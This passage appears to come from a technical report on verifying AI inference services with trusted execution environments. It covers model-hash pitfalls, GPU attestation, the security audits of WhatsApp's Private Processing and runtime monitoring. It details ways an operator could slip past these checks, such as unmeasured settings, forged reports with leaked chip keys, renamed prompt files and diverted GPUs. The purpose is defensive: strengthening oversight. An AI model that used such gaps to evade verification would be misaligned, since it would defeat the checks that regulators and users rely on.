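Large models often come as dozens of files. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) logs files so that the verifier can accept any approved version. A developer can therefore replace one file without anyone having to change the launch measurement. Sokolov points to IMA as an existing way to supply the model measurement that his experiment lacked.

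IMA has to read each file in full to hash it, so measuring a model this way takes about as long as hashing the whole model. IMA covers only the files its policy selects. One built-in policy covers programs when they run and files that the administrator account opens for reading. With that policy, a model server running under an ordinary account could open its weights without creating a log entry, so an operator who wants to attest the model has to write a rule that includes the weights.

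In its measuring mode, IMA records files but does not block them. If a verifier approves a report and the server later opens a different model, the new entry appears only in the next report. The log keeps its entries until the machine restarts. If the policy covers model files and the server has opened two models, the log lists both but does not show which one answered a particular request.

### Enforcing a measured configuration file

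A measured boot program can also run first and enforce a measured configuration file, as in the Tinfoil design that Gloria Z describes. The kernel's boot arguments commit to the configuration file, and the small initial file system contains the boot program, so a launch measurement of the arguments and the file system fixes both the rules and the code that enforces them. The boot program adds the results of its checks, including the GPU attestations, to the report that the processor signs.

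The configuration file can hold the root of a hash tree for the weights, so this design can work with dm-verity. The file can also list the inference engine, the filter and their settings. An auditor then needs to read only this file and the boot program that enforces it.

The auditor has to look for exceptions in that file. Duddu and colleagues' system uses Gramine, software that runs ordinary applications inside SGX, and Gramine has a similar file, called a manifest, that can contain such exceptions. The launch measurement includes a hash of each file that the manifest lists as "trusted", and Gramine checks the file when the application uses it. Gramine doesn't check files listed as "allowed". If an engineer listed the weights as "allowed", the manifest would still have a valid hash, but the operator could load any model.

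Startup checks also do not stop a compromised kernel from changing files after the boot program has approved them. The same risk applies to dm-verity and IMA, since both are part of the kernel. Gloria Z recommends leaving out unneeded components that can alter the service's state, such as package managers.

### When a model hash does not identify the model

A matching hash shows that two byte sequences are the same, but whether they represent the same model depends on what the sequences include. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could give two models with very different behavior the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

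Two different models can have the same hash if the scheme hashes the model's numbers but leaves out how they are arranged, perhaps to hide the architecture from competitors. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4. If the software fills a matrix row by row, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4). If it fills the matrix column by column, the rows are (1, 3) and (2, 4). The bytes and their hash are the same, but for the input (1, 0), the first matrix gives (1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2). Similarly, two layers of equal size could swap places without changing the hash if it covers neither their names nor their order. Hashing a complete model file usually avoids these problems, because common formats store the names, shapes and number types at the start of the file.

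Chantasantitam and colleagues had to solve a related problem for training data, which software often reads in random order. A chained hash would give a different result on every run. They instead turn each record into a large number and multiply the numbers together:

M = h(d₁ ∥ 1) × h(d₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∥ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns its input into a number, and q is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so M does not depend on the order in which the records are read. But each input to h includes the record's position, so M changes if an operator swaps two records.

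They suggest using the same method for weights that do not fit in memory. It would be slow for small blocks, since their system took about 2.4 milliseconds per record. At that rate, one worker would need almost 23 hours to process the 34 million blocks of the 140 GB model. A version based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by 47% in one of their tests. For software that reads only part of a dataset, they recommend a hash tree.

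Hashing the weights too early is another mistake. Many services convert a model from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4 when they load it, to save memory. If the code hashes the 16-bit file and then converts it, the same hash can correspond to several models that give different answers. The measurement has to cover either the converted weights or the conversion program and all its settings.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol that keeps track of the conversion:

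1. A TEE converts the model and signs a report with the hashes of the original and the converted version.
2. Another TEE runs the auditor's tests on the converted version and signs a report that ties its hash to the test code, the test data and the score.
3. The TEE that serves users downloads both reports from a public log. It hashes the model it receives and stops if the hash does not match.
4. With each answer, it provides a report that links the model, the audit score, the prompt and the answer.

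The researchers say the conversion report lets a developer deploy the original model after an audit of the converted one, because others can accept the audit as a valid approximation. But in their own tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4%, while the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap to precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in. The report proves that one model came from the other, but a regulator who relies on the audit score would still want the auditor to test the version that users get.

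Attesting the conversion takes little time by comparison. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' test, hashing both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and producing the report added 39 seconds to a conversion that took about 13 minutes.

Adapters cause a different kind of gap, because they leave the original weights unchanged, so a hash of those weights is the same with or without an adapter. With an adapter, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adds only 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many, but it can change the model's answers considerably.

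Chantasantitam and colleagues list adapters among the things to measure when someone adjusts a model. Their definition for answering a prompt covers the prompt, the model, the tokenizer, the answer and the GPU's report, but has no entry for an adapter or for the sampling settings. A verifier relying on such a report therefore has to check that the measured code either loads no adapter or merges the adapter into the weights before hashing them.

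One way to cover all the parts is to hash each of them and then hash the results together:

D = H(H(weights) ∥ H(adapters) ∥ H(tokenizer) ∥ H(configuration))

Each inner hash has the same length, so it is clear where one part ends and the next begins. If there is no adapter, the scheme should use a fixed value in its place, so that a verifier can tell "no adapter" from "adapter not measured". The system prompt and sampling settings change more often, so they can go in a separate register or log entry, which lets an operator edit them without changing the model's reference value.

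Even a complete D does not let an auditor check an answer by reproducing it. Sokolov points out that if a model picks its words partly at random, an auditor cannot reproduce its answer by running it again on the same input. The measurement would also have to include the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when the answer began. The auditor would also need the same numerical software and hardware, because GPUs add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding errors.

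### What a GPU report covers

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype shows why a practical service needs GPUs inside the protected environment, or enclave. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for an unprotected GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction puts the method's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The researchers expect that a version with confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

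A GPU's attestation report describes the device and its state. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the report covers the driver, the firmware and the configuration, including whether confidential computing mode is on. It does not cover the weights or the prompts, which enter the GPU's memory later as ordinary data. A GPU running the audited model and one running a different model can therefore produce reports with the same measurements.

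The evidence about the weights has to come from the virtual machine, where measured code hashes them and then sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. For this to support the claim, the GPU that produced the report must be the one at the other end of the link. Otherwise, an operator could attach an unprotected GPU and present a genuine report from another one. Composite attestation ties the two devices together:

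1. While the virtual machine starts, it and the GPU authenticate each other's messages and agree on encryption keys, using an industry protocol called SPDM. The GPU signs with a key that derives from its hardware identity key.
2. The virtual machine requests a report from that GPU, with a fresh nonce.
3. Measured code adds a hash of the GPU's report to the evidence that the processor signs.
4. The verifier checks both reports against the manufacturers' certificates and the reference values.
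5. The key server releases the key for the weights. The virtual machine decrypts and hashes them, and sends them to the GPU.

NVIDIA runs a service that performs the checks in step 4, combining the GPU's report with the measurements from an AMD or Intel processor. NVIDIA says this typically happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests. In most of Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, producing the evidence from both devices took about a second, so a verifier could request fresh evidence fairly often.

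Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found none under their assumptions. The model treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit, so it does not test what happens if the operator reassigns the GPU. The researchers also exclude physical attacks, such as swapping GPUs by hand, and leaks through side channels like timing. An operator with full access to its own data center might be able to exploit these gaps.

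### Models on several GPUs or machines

Chantasantitam and colleagues' design assumes that the model fits on one GPU, but the 140 GB model is too large for the H100 in their test, which has 94 GB of memory. They suggest lowering the model's precision, and at 1 byte per parameter it would shrink to 70 GB and fit. The auditor would have to approve the converted model separately, because it would have its own hash and might behave differently.

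A model can instead be divided among several GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of confidential computing. NVIDIA now supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine on its HGX B200 and B300 servers, and encrypts the traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between them. In NVIDIA's own test with a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server, turning on confidential computing lowered throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. These figures are for steady operation and exclude the time to load and hash the weights.

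If a deployment uses eight GPUs, the verifier needs a report from each and has to know to expect eight. Seven valid reports give no information about an eighth GPU that also handles users' prompts. The measured code should therefore list every attached GPU and refuse to load the model if any of them has no valid report or is not in confidential mode.

When a model spans several machines, each machine has its own virtual machine and its own launch measurement, and intermediate results travel between them over a network. Separate reports from each machine do not secure this traffic, and neither does NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, which leaves applications to set up secure channels. Each machine has to check the other machines' reports before it sends them anything, and the encryption keys have to be tied to those reports. A replacement machine has to pass the same checks before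 it joins.

The relying party could ask for evidence from every machine, but this would be impractical for a phone app that talks to a large service. The relying party could instead check only the machine that receives its prompt, if the measured code there checks all the other machines against a fixed list of reference values. The whole claim then depends on that code and that list, so an auditor has to examine both.

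A hash tree suits this arrangement. If two machines each load half of the 140 GB model, each can check its own 17 million blocks against the same root without reading the other half. The measured configuration has to specify which half each machine loads, because otherwise both could load the first half and pass every check on the blocks they read. Chantasantitam and colleagues propose something similar for training, where each machine attests to its share of the data and a verifier combines the hashes. They leave open how to handle a compromised machine and how complicated the verification would become.

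## What auditors found outside the measurement of WhatsApp's AI service

In early 2025, Meta hired two security firms to review an AI service it was preparing to launch in WhatsApp. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers the review by Trail of Bits, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) covers the one by NCC Group. Both firms could read the source code, so their reports describe in unusual detail the gaps a well-funded company left in a real attestation.

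WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the devices in a conversation can read them. A model that summarizes unread messages also needs access to their text, and the larger models don't fit on a phone, so a service called Private Processing sends the messages to a TEE in Meta's data centers. Meta promises in its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) that this "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else."

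### How Private Processing works

A request for a summary goes through these steps:

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it is a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose it is.
2. It connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address. This makes it hard for Meta to single out one person's requests and send them to a compromised machine.
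3. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, called the orchestrator, sends the app an attestation report. If any check fails, the app closes the connection without sending any messages.
4. If the checks pass, the app sends the messages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator checks the attestations of other confidential virtual machines, which have NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and forwards the messages to them. In the version that the firms audited, one machine wrote the summary and another checked it against Meta's standards.

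The launch measurement covers the usual boot components, including a small initial file system that contains a hash of the main file system and checks it before use. Programs in the main file system then load the models, the prompts and the rest of the service.

The app has no fixed reference value for the virtual machine's software, because Meta releases a new version about once a week. Instead, Cloudflare, a separate company, keeps a public log of hashes and signs each entry. The app accepts any version whose hash has a valid signature from the right part of the log. Cloudflare's signature shows that Meta logged the hash, not that anyone examined the software. Hess and colleagues describe the aim as "eventual transparency", which allows for malicious code in the software as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually.

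The log also covers models and system prompts, but Meta publishes only their hashes and keeps the contents private. It makes the programs available to eligible researchers, but may delay this, typically by no more than 90 days, if a program contains a security fix that is still confidential.

The app comes with AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key, a list of revoked AMD certificates, minimum firmware versions and the required processor settings. It uses these to check the report's signature, the firmware and the settings. It also checks that the report contains the app's nonce and the connection's key, and that every item has a log entry that is still valid. Several of these checks were missing or incomplete when the auditors began.

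### The two audits

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had access to running machines and tested the virtual machines with hypervisors they had modified. The attackers they considered included Meta employees with physical access to the hardware, but they did not attempt physical attacks. They also did not review the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA or the services of Fastly and Cloudflare. They checked Meta's fixes in April and May.

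The auditors' final report, dated August 2025, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In April 2026, Trail of Bits published a shorter account for other developers, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025. Specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI mostly read source code and did some testing of running systems. They reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because it planned further development.

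Bakos Lang and colleagues also judged the service against seven assurances that Meta had written. They confirmed that only the user can start the processing, and found no sign that the service keeps messages afterward. They were more cautious about the assurance that any deviation from the approved system would stop the flow of data. That assurance depends mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's technology, which they describe as fairly new and as having an imperfect track record.

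### Inputs outside the measurement

When each virtual machine started, it read a disk image supplied by the host computer. The image held certificates, log signatures and settings, and no measurement covered it (finding 13). One file in the image set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Some of these can change which code a program runs, so a Meta employee who controlled the host could have run their own code inside the TEE. The launch measurement would still have matched the log, and the app would have sent the user's messages even though the privacy promise was false.

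Meta restricted the environment variables instead of measuring them. According to Trail of Bits, their values can now contain only letters, digits and a few symbols, and the software checks for variables known to be dangerous. Under the definition of completeness, the promise holds only if every setting the software still accepts is harmless. This is harder to establish than a cap on a filter's threshold, because it requires knowing all the dangerous variables. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta stop passing outside data through environment variables in the long term.

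Finding 17, the other high-severity case, concerned ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They are not part of the initial memory that AMD's processor measures, so the operator could change them without changing the launch measurement. False tables could have given the operator access to the memory that the TEE protects. When AMD learned of the problem, it recommended measuring the tables with a software TPM.

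Meta modified its bootloader. Trail of Bits reports that the bootloader now verifies signatures on the tables and that tampering changes the measurement, which would combine both remedies. Meta mentions only added checks against corrupted tables, which would be a restriction.

NCC Group found a similar gap in the choice of devices. The hypervisor could attach network interfaces to the virtual machine, and private data could have left through them. Meta fixed this by restriction too. The virtual machine now has no network interfaces and communicates only through a few controlled channels.

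Two less severe findings by Trail of Bits also involved data from the host. Finding 14 concerned how the virtual machine copied files from the disk image, and finding 22 concerned unneeded hardware ports through which the hypervisor could pass data in. Meta resolved both.

### Checks that nobody made

In other cases the evidence existed or was easy to obtain, but the software that relied on it did not check it properly.

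- **Freshness (finding 7).** The attestation report did not include a nonce from the app, so the orchestrator could use one report for any number of connections. Someone who broke into a TEE once and took its connection key could have gone on impersonating the service from an ordinary computer. Every report now includes a random number from the app.
- **Firmware version (finding 8).** The app required a minimum version of AMD's security firmware, but it read the version from the report, which that firmware produces. Compromised old firmware could have claimed to be current and reported any launch measurement it liked. AMD's certificate for the chip's key also states the version, and the firmware cannot change the certificate. The app now checks the certificate too. NCC Group's findings include the same omission.
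- **The right log (finding 20).** Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored, and the app accepted a signature from any of them. A Meta employee could have run malicious software and recorded it only where researchers were unlikely to look. The app now accepts only entries from the part of the log that belongs to the service it is contacting.
- **The GPU's attestation (finding 28).** The virtual machines turned on the GPUs' confidential mode but did not request their attestation reports. They therefore had no proof that they were sending messages to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in that mode. Each one now checks the GPU's report against NVIDIA's reference values as it starts, and shuts down if the check fails.

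All four findings were high severity, and Trail of Bits lists them all as resolved. Measuring more of the virtual machine would not have fixed any of them.

Such an error can easily go unnoticed. In finding 23, rated low severity, the virtual machine checked its models and prompts against the log but started the service even if the check failed. Hess and colleagues discovered this by altering a file and watching the service start normally. Trail of Bits thinks such tests, which give a system bad inputs to see whether it refuses them, would have caught many of the other issues too.

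### Which chips to trust, and what the software does

The app accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor with the required firmware and settings, wherever the processor was (finding 10). Researchers with physical access had extracted signing keys from some AMD processors. The keys were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. A Meta employee with one of these keys could have signed a report containing the approved measurement without using a genuine processor or running the approved software.

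Hess and colleagues recommended that the app accept only listed processors. A list does not protect against someone who extracts the key from a listed processor, so they also recommended locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and records of who has handled each machine. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized machines in an external log and considers this sufficient. The auditors marked the finding as partly resolved.

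Meta's white paper includes these identities among the items the company logs, but does not state outright that the app rejects a processor missing from the list. If the app does not reject it, the log helps researchers notice a suspicious processor afterward but does not stop a user's messages from reaching it. NCC Group's verdict depends on the same point, because Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks improbable on the assumption that the service verifies that its devices belong to Meta.

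Finding 18 concerned the reference value. Nobody outside Meta could rebuild the virtual machine's software from source code and compare the hashes. Meta's engineers also compiled part of the boot firmware by hand, without an automatic check that the result matched reviewed code. The auditors judged that one engineer could have added malicious code that nobody, including Meta's own security staff, was likely ever to find. The measurement would have covered that code, and its hash would have been in the public log.

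Meta has since automated its builds and verifies where each program came from. This makes it harder for one engineer to act alone, but outsiders still can't reproduce the whole result, so the auditors marked this finding as partly resolved too. NCC Group similarly concluded that users have to trust Meta not to put malicious behavior into the closed-source parts.

### What Meta left open

Before the launch, Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight open. Trail of Bits writes that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but this overstates the fixes for findings 10 and 18, two high-severity issues that Meta only partly resolved. The other two partly resolved issues were informational, the lowest rating. Meta's operating-system kernel could not yet enforce some of AMD's optional protections. Meta also kept a version of an encryption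 library with a known minor flaw, because the newest version slowed the service considerably.

The eight open issues have low or informational severity, and Meta gave a reason for each.

| Open issue | Severity | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employees might narrow down who sent a request by region and timing (4) | Informational | Difficult once the service has many users; Meta plans to change how the app fetches credentials |
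| The app might log sensitive data (5) | Low | Meta relies on code review and on collecting little data |
| Other data about users might help to identify their requests (6) | Informational | Meta has seen no evidence that these logs allow it |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic (12) | Informational | Meta is working on stronger encryption and thinks users' anonymity makes such attacks unlikely |
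| An observer can see the length of an encrypted answer (16) | Low | A sophisticated attack would reveal very little |
| Hashes of models and prompts leave out file names (19) | Low | These files cannot contain code, and Meta limits who can change them |
| The host might infer words from patterns of memory use (26) | Informational | Meta will follow the research and continue to strengthen the system |
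| The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty (27) | Informational | An attack would require two companies to collude |

The auditors' summary describes finding 19 as resolved, but their status tables list it as unresolved. The finding concerned folders of private files, such as a set of prompts. The system hashed each file, put the hashes in order of file name, and hashed the result:

D = H(H(file 1) ∥ H(file 2) ∥ …)

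D did not include the file names. An employee could therefore change which prompt the service read, without changing D, by renaming the files and keeping their order.

Meta's reason is reasonable for a privacy promise, because a prompt that contains no code usually cannot send a message anywhere. It would not satisfy a regulator who wants to know which prompt the model received. For that purpose, an issue that the auditors rated as low severity would be serious.

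### The design in October 2026

Meta has since changed the service so that a measured program in the virtual machine loads the application as a separate container, after checking its hash and log entry. Keeping the application separate lets Meta update it without rebuilding the rest of the system. The container cannot change until the virtual machine restarts.

Trail of Bits had commented on this design only as a proposal. Hess and colleagues warned that an attacker who escaped from a compromised container into the surrounding virtual machine could report false measurements for the containers. They recommended that the loader reject any package without a valid log entry, and the current loader checks for one. NCC Group's review did include containers.

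Both firms found that an operator could keep using an old version with known flaws because its log entry remained valid indefinitely. To address this, log entries now expire after weeks for the virtual machine's base software and after months for models. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each signature on the list lasts 24 hours.

The service is also designed to send some data out of the TEE. If a question needs current information, a model writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search provider. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so at most 500 characters can leave per prompt. The queries do not carry the user's identity. Users can see each query and turn web search off.

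The limits reduce how much can leak, but the model and its system prompt determine which words go into a query, and Meta keeps the contents of both private. A changed prompt could make the model include more of a private conversation in its queries without any new code. Meta's reason for leaving finding 19 open is therefore weaker when web search is on. To judge the privacy promise in that case, outsiders would need to know the model's instructions.

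### Whether other services have the same gaps

Trail of Bits concludes that the problems were implementation and deployment errors, not fundamental flaws in TEEs. This is right for most of the high-severity findings, since Meta could resolve six of the eight by changing its own software. Finding 10 fits that conclusion less well because, although Meta could have been stricter about which processors it accepted, the danger came from keys that had already leaked from AMD's hardware.

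The firm also calls the issues "subtle flaws that other TEE deployments are likely to replicate." It sells security reviews, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the findings partly support it. Meta designed the disk image with the environment variables itself, and other companies may have nothing like it. But any service that starts virtual machines this way on AMD's hardware has to protect the ACPI tables separately. Reading the firmware version from the report is also an easy mistake, because the number is easy to find and looks authoritative. An operator who follows the usual steps and never hires an auditor could easily have both problems.

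WhatsApp's service shows that a valid report from an unaudited service is weak evidence for the operator's claim. Meta built Private Processing to be attested, but the reports would still have passed while the privacy promise was false. One case cannot show how common such gaps are. Both firms examined the service while Meta was still developing it, and another company's service might be simpler or better tested. The findings also don't show that anyone's private messages were exposed, because the main fixes came before the launch.

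The audit only partly supports Gloria Z's judgment that coverage gaps are perhaps the most likely failure. Of the eight high-severity findings, only two clearly involved inputs outside the measurement: the environment variables and the hardware tables. The missing GPU attestation could count as a third. The other five concerned checks in the app, the choice of trusted processors, or outsiders' inability to examine the software.

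Even two audits may not find everything. None of the 28 issues Trail of Bits reported directly matches NCC Group's finding about network interfaces, although both firms reviewed the service in the same half-year. Their reviews took about 175 working days in total, plus five that Trail of Bits later spent checking Meta's fixes. Meta replaces the virtual machine's base software about once a week, so a user in October 2026 is relying on audits of code from 2025 and on whoever has examined the versions released since then.

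## What a complete measurement does not show

Suppose an operator has closed every gap of the kind WhatsApp's auditors found, so the measurement covers every file and setting that matters, and nobody has stolen the chip's key. A relying party that checks the report then knows exactly which files one machine loaded. It does not know what those files do, whether they are still running unaltered, whether its own connection leads to that machine, or what the other machines in the building are doing.

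### From a hash to the source code

An auditor checks whether a safety filter screens every request by reading and testing the filter's source code. But the machine runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, and the measurement is a hash of that binary. An operator could publish harmless source code and run a binary built from something else. Gloria Z thinks that open source code and a matching hash mean little without build provenance, which is evidence that the binary came from the published source.

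A reproducible build provides the strongest evidence, because an auditor can repeat it:

1. The developer records every input to the build, including the source code, compiler, system libraries and build scripts, and identifies each one by its hash.
2. The auditor obtains the same inputs and builds the binary on a separate computer.
3. The auditor calculates the measurement that this binary should produce and compares it with the operator's reference value.

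If an auditor builds the software from source and gets the same measurement as the attested one, the auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's build machine. The auditor still has to trust the compiler, since a compiler that adds malicious code would add it to both the auditor's binary and the operator's.

Most software builds can't be reproduced exactly yet, because they often include steps that depend on the particular machine. Gloria Z describes a common alternative, in which a trusted outside builder such as GitHub Actions compiles the source and signs a statement that links it to the binary. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how secure such a process is. A trusted builder makes it harder for one engineer to slip in code by hand, as could have happened with WhatsApp's boot firmware. But outsiders who can't repeat the build have to trust the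 builder.

### What outsiders could check on a Google Cloud machine

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, tests how much of this an outsider can do on a real platform. CENSUS used an early-access Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and tried to match the reported values with software it could examine.

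| Component | What CENSUS could establish |
|---|---|
| Boot sequence of a public Ubuntu system | Several runtime registers matched the expected values; CENSUS did not calculate one of them in advance |
| Google's firmware for the virtual machine | The launch measurement matched, but Google did not provide the source code |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine | The report contained its hash, but Intel offered no way to rebuild the module |
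| Intel's quoting enclave, which signs the report | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and the hash matched |
| GPU firmware | The GPU's report covered it, but did not vouch for the driver that loads it |

A manufacturer can let others reproduce its software, as Intel does for the quoting enclave. Intel publishes the source code, along with instructions that fix the operating system, tools and build environment. But CENSUS found that the build script reuses an old environment if one is present, which can change the output.

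Google's firmware was harder to check. CENSUS used a public tool to confirm that the machine had started with a binary that Google had signed. But without the source, an outsider has to trust the binary or reverse-engineer it, working out what the program does from its machine instructions.

The TDX module matters more for privacy, because it keeps the hypervisor out of the virtual machine's memory. CENSUS had to treat the module's hash as an unexplained number. The field for the module's signer was also empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel was the signer. An outsider could therefore check the program that signs the report, but not the module whose measurements it signs.

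The GPU driver needs separate evidence because it sets up the encrypted link to the GPU. CENSUS recommends covering the driver from the processor's side, with dm-verity or Linux's measurement log. A complete measurement would include the driver, but someone would still have to find out what it does.

All these results describe an early-access service in April 2025. Google or Intel could fill the gaps in the source code and build instructions without changing the hardware.

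### When the code or weights are secret

AI companies often want to keep their inference software secret as well as their weights. An auditor can read secret code under a confidentiality agreement, build it, and publish the reference value. Everyone else then relies on the auditor's judgment. A TEE could do the build and sign a report containing the hashes of the source and the binary, much as Schnabl and colleagues used one to convert a model. The auditor would not have to repeat the build, but would still have to read the source and review the changes in every new release.

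Gloria Z leaves open whether an audit can work if the weights and the model's architecture stay secret. If the weights and the user's prompt are treated as numbers on which the software does arithmetic, hiding them hinders the auditor little. But real inference software is more complicated, and the auditor might not be able to judge whether it is correct without seeing all of it.

What an auditor needs to inspect probably depends on what the operator claims. If the operator promises only privacy and the model has no tools, the auditor needs the code but usually not the weights. If the operator claims that the model refuses dangerous requests, publishing the weights would not prove it, because nobody can predict every answer by reading billions of numbers. The evidence has to come from tests. Schnabl and colleagues showed how to tie a test score to the hash of a secret model. The score still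 describes only the prompts in the test, and a user may find an untested prompt that the model fails to refuse.

### Checking again after launch

An attacker might break into the virtual machine an hour after it starts, through a bug in the approved software. A complete measurement rules this out in principle, because the property has to hold for every request, including one that exploits a bug, but in practice nobody can prove that it does for a whole Linux kernel and inference engine.

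Asking the processor for another report after a break-in doesn't help much. The launch measurement stays the same, and an attacker who controls the kernel can stop it from adding anything to the runtime registers. New evidence has to come from software that inspects the running system.

The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues sets out how to collect this evidence repeatedly, by default every 60 seconds:

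1. A program inside the TEE hashes the kernel tables that direct system calls and interrupts. It also lists the kernel's loaded modules, newly started programs and outgoing network connections.
2. A second program, the appraiser, compares this evidence with a list of what it should find. It runs inside the TEE or in a more privileged part of the same protected environment, so private memory contents don't have to leave.
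3. A publishing service signs the verdict, together with a counter that only goes up, so nobody can pass off an old verdict as a new one.
4. The relying party acts on the verdict. After a failure it can withhold keys or block traffic. If the machine stops reporting, the framework treats the silence as a failure after two intervals.

A break-in just after a check can go unnoticed for about a minute, or two minutes if the attacker stops the reports. If the server answers 10 requests a second, that exposes about 600 or 1,200 prompts. A shorter interval between checks reduces the exposure but uses more computing time. Spina and colleagues recommend letting a relying party request an immediate check, for example after news of a vulnerability.

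A single report at startup would miss everything in the following table. Repeated checks would catch some of it.

| Change or misuse after launch | Do repeated checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone loads an unapproved kernel module | Yes, if it is still loaded at the next check |
| An unapproved program starts | Yes |
| A program contacts an unapproved address | Yes |
| An attacker redirects kernel functions without altering the tables | Only if the monitor also lists active redirections |
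| An attacker changes a value in memory, such as the filter's threshold | Usually not |
| A program leaks data through an approved connection | Usually not |
| A user persuades the approved model to give a harmful answer | No |

The timing of checks matters most for kernel tables, because an attacker could alter a table and restore it before the next check. Starting a program or opening a connection is harder to hide between checks because it creates a separate record. The draft leaves it to outside monitoring tools to detect changes in the model's answers and does not yet define what evidence those tools should supply.

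The monitor also adds software that somebody has to trust. A tampered appraiser could approve anything, so the draft recommends measuring its settings too. The application's operator normally lists which programs and connections are expected. This suits an operator who wants to catch intruders. But a regulator who distrusts the operator would have to approve the list, since otherwise the operator could add its own logging program to it.

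Spina and colleagues describe a machine as effectively inert once it loses its keys. This is true of software that keeps requesting keys to read its data. A language model's server has already decrypted the weights into memory, so it could keep answering requests unless the relying party also cut off its traffic. The draft recommends replacing a machine that fails with a fresh one that passes every check from the beginning, rather than repairing it.

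### Whether the attested machine is at the other end

A user's app may verify a report from an honest machine and still send the prompt to a different one. CENSUS's test setup guarded against this in the usual way, by tying the server's connection to the attestation report.

In a 2026 talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Muhammad Usama Sardar reported that formal analysis had found weaknesses in several ways of combining attestation with TLS (the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections), including the one in Meta's AI service. He said the weaknesses could leave a client connected to a machine other than the one it had verified, and that the vendors and the IETF had acknowledged them.

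This finding is narrower than the possible flaw in attestation itself described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, because the attestation report can still describe the attested machine accurately. However, an accurate report about the wrong machine does not protect a user who is about to send a prompt. Trail of Bits had not found the problem in its review of WhatsApp's service, which suggests that a code audit cannot replace a formal analysis of the protocol.

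The IETF has a working group on the subject. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for evidence that is fresh for each connection and for researchers to analyze the protocol while the group writes it. By late September 2026, the group had adopted one document, on use cases and security goals, and the proposed protocols were still drafts by individual authors.

One proposal, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), sends the evidence after the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Spina and colleagues say that researchers have proved this general approach secure against the problem, but Sardar describes the specific proposal as still under analysis. For somebody building a service now, it is promising but unfinished.

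Existing services may not be able to change their software to suit a new protocol. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch for these services. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary key for a connection came from inside the protected environment, and holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It requires no changes to the application, its certificates or its TLS software.

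A secure protocol still fails if the encrypted connection ends before it reaches the TEE. Large services often put a load balancer in front of their servers, which decrypts each request, reads it, and encrypts it again for the server it chooses. The user's app then sees the load balancer's key instead of the attested one. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. They recommend a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, or a second encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

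TLS lets a returning client resume an earlier session without repeating the whole handshake, so the attestation may be as old as the first connection. The MITRE draft suggests turning resumption off, limiting it to one attestation interval, or having the client check the machine's current status before sending anything.

### What the rest of the data center is doing

A regulator may want to know that a company runs only approved models, but a report covers one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second one with a different model or no monitoring. Because the two are isolated, the approved machine cannot detect the other. The company could also leave some GPUs out of the attested system.

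Her example is a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the company diverts 1% of this capacity to secret training, the calculation is:

- 100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations a second = 10¹⁷ operations a second
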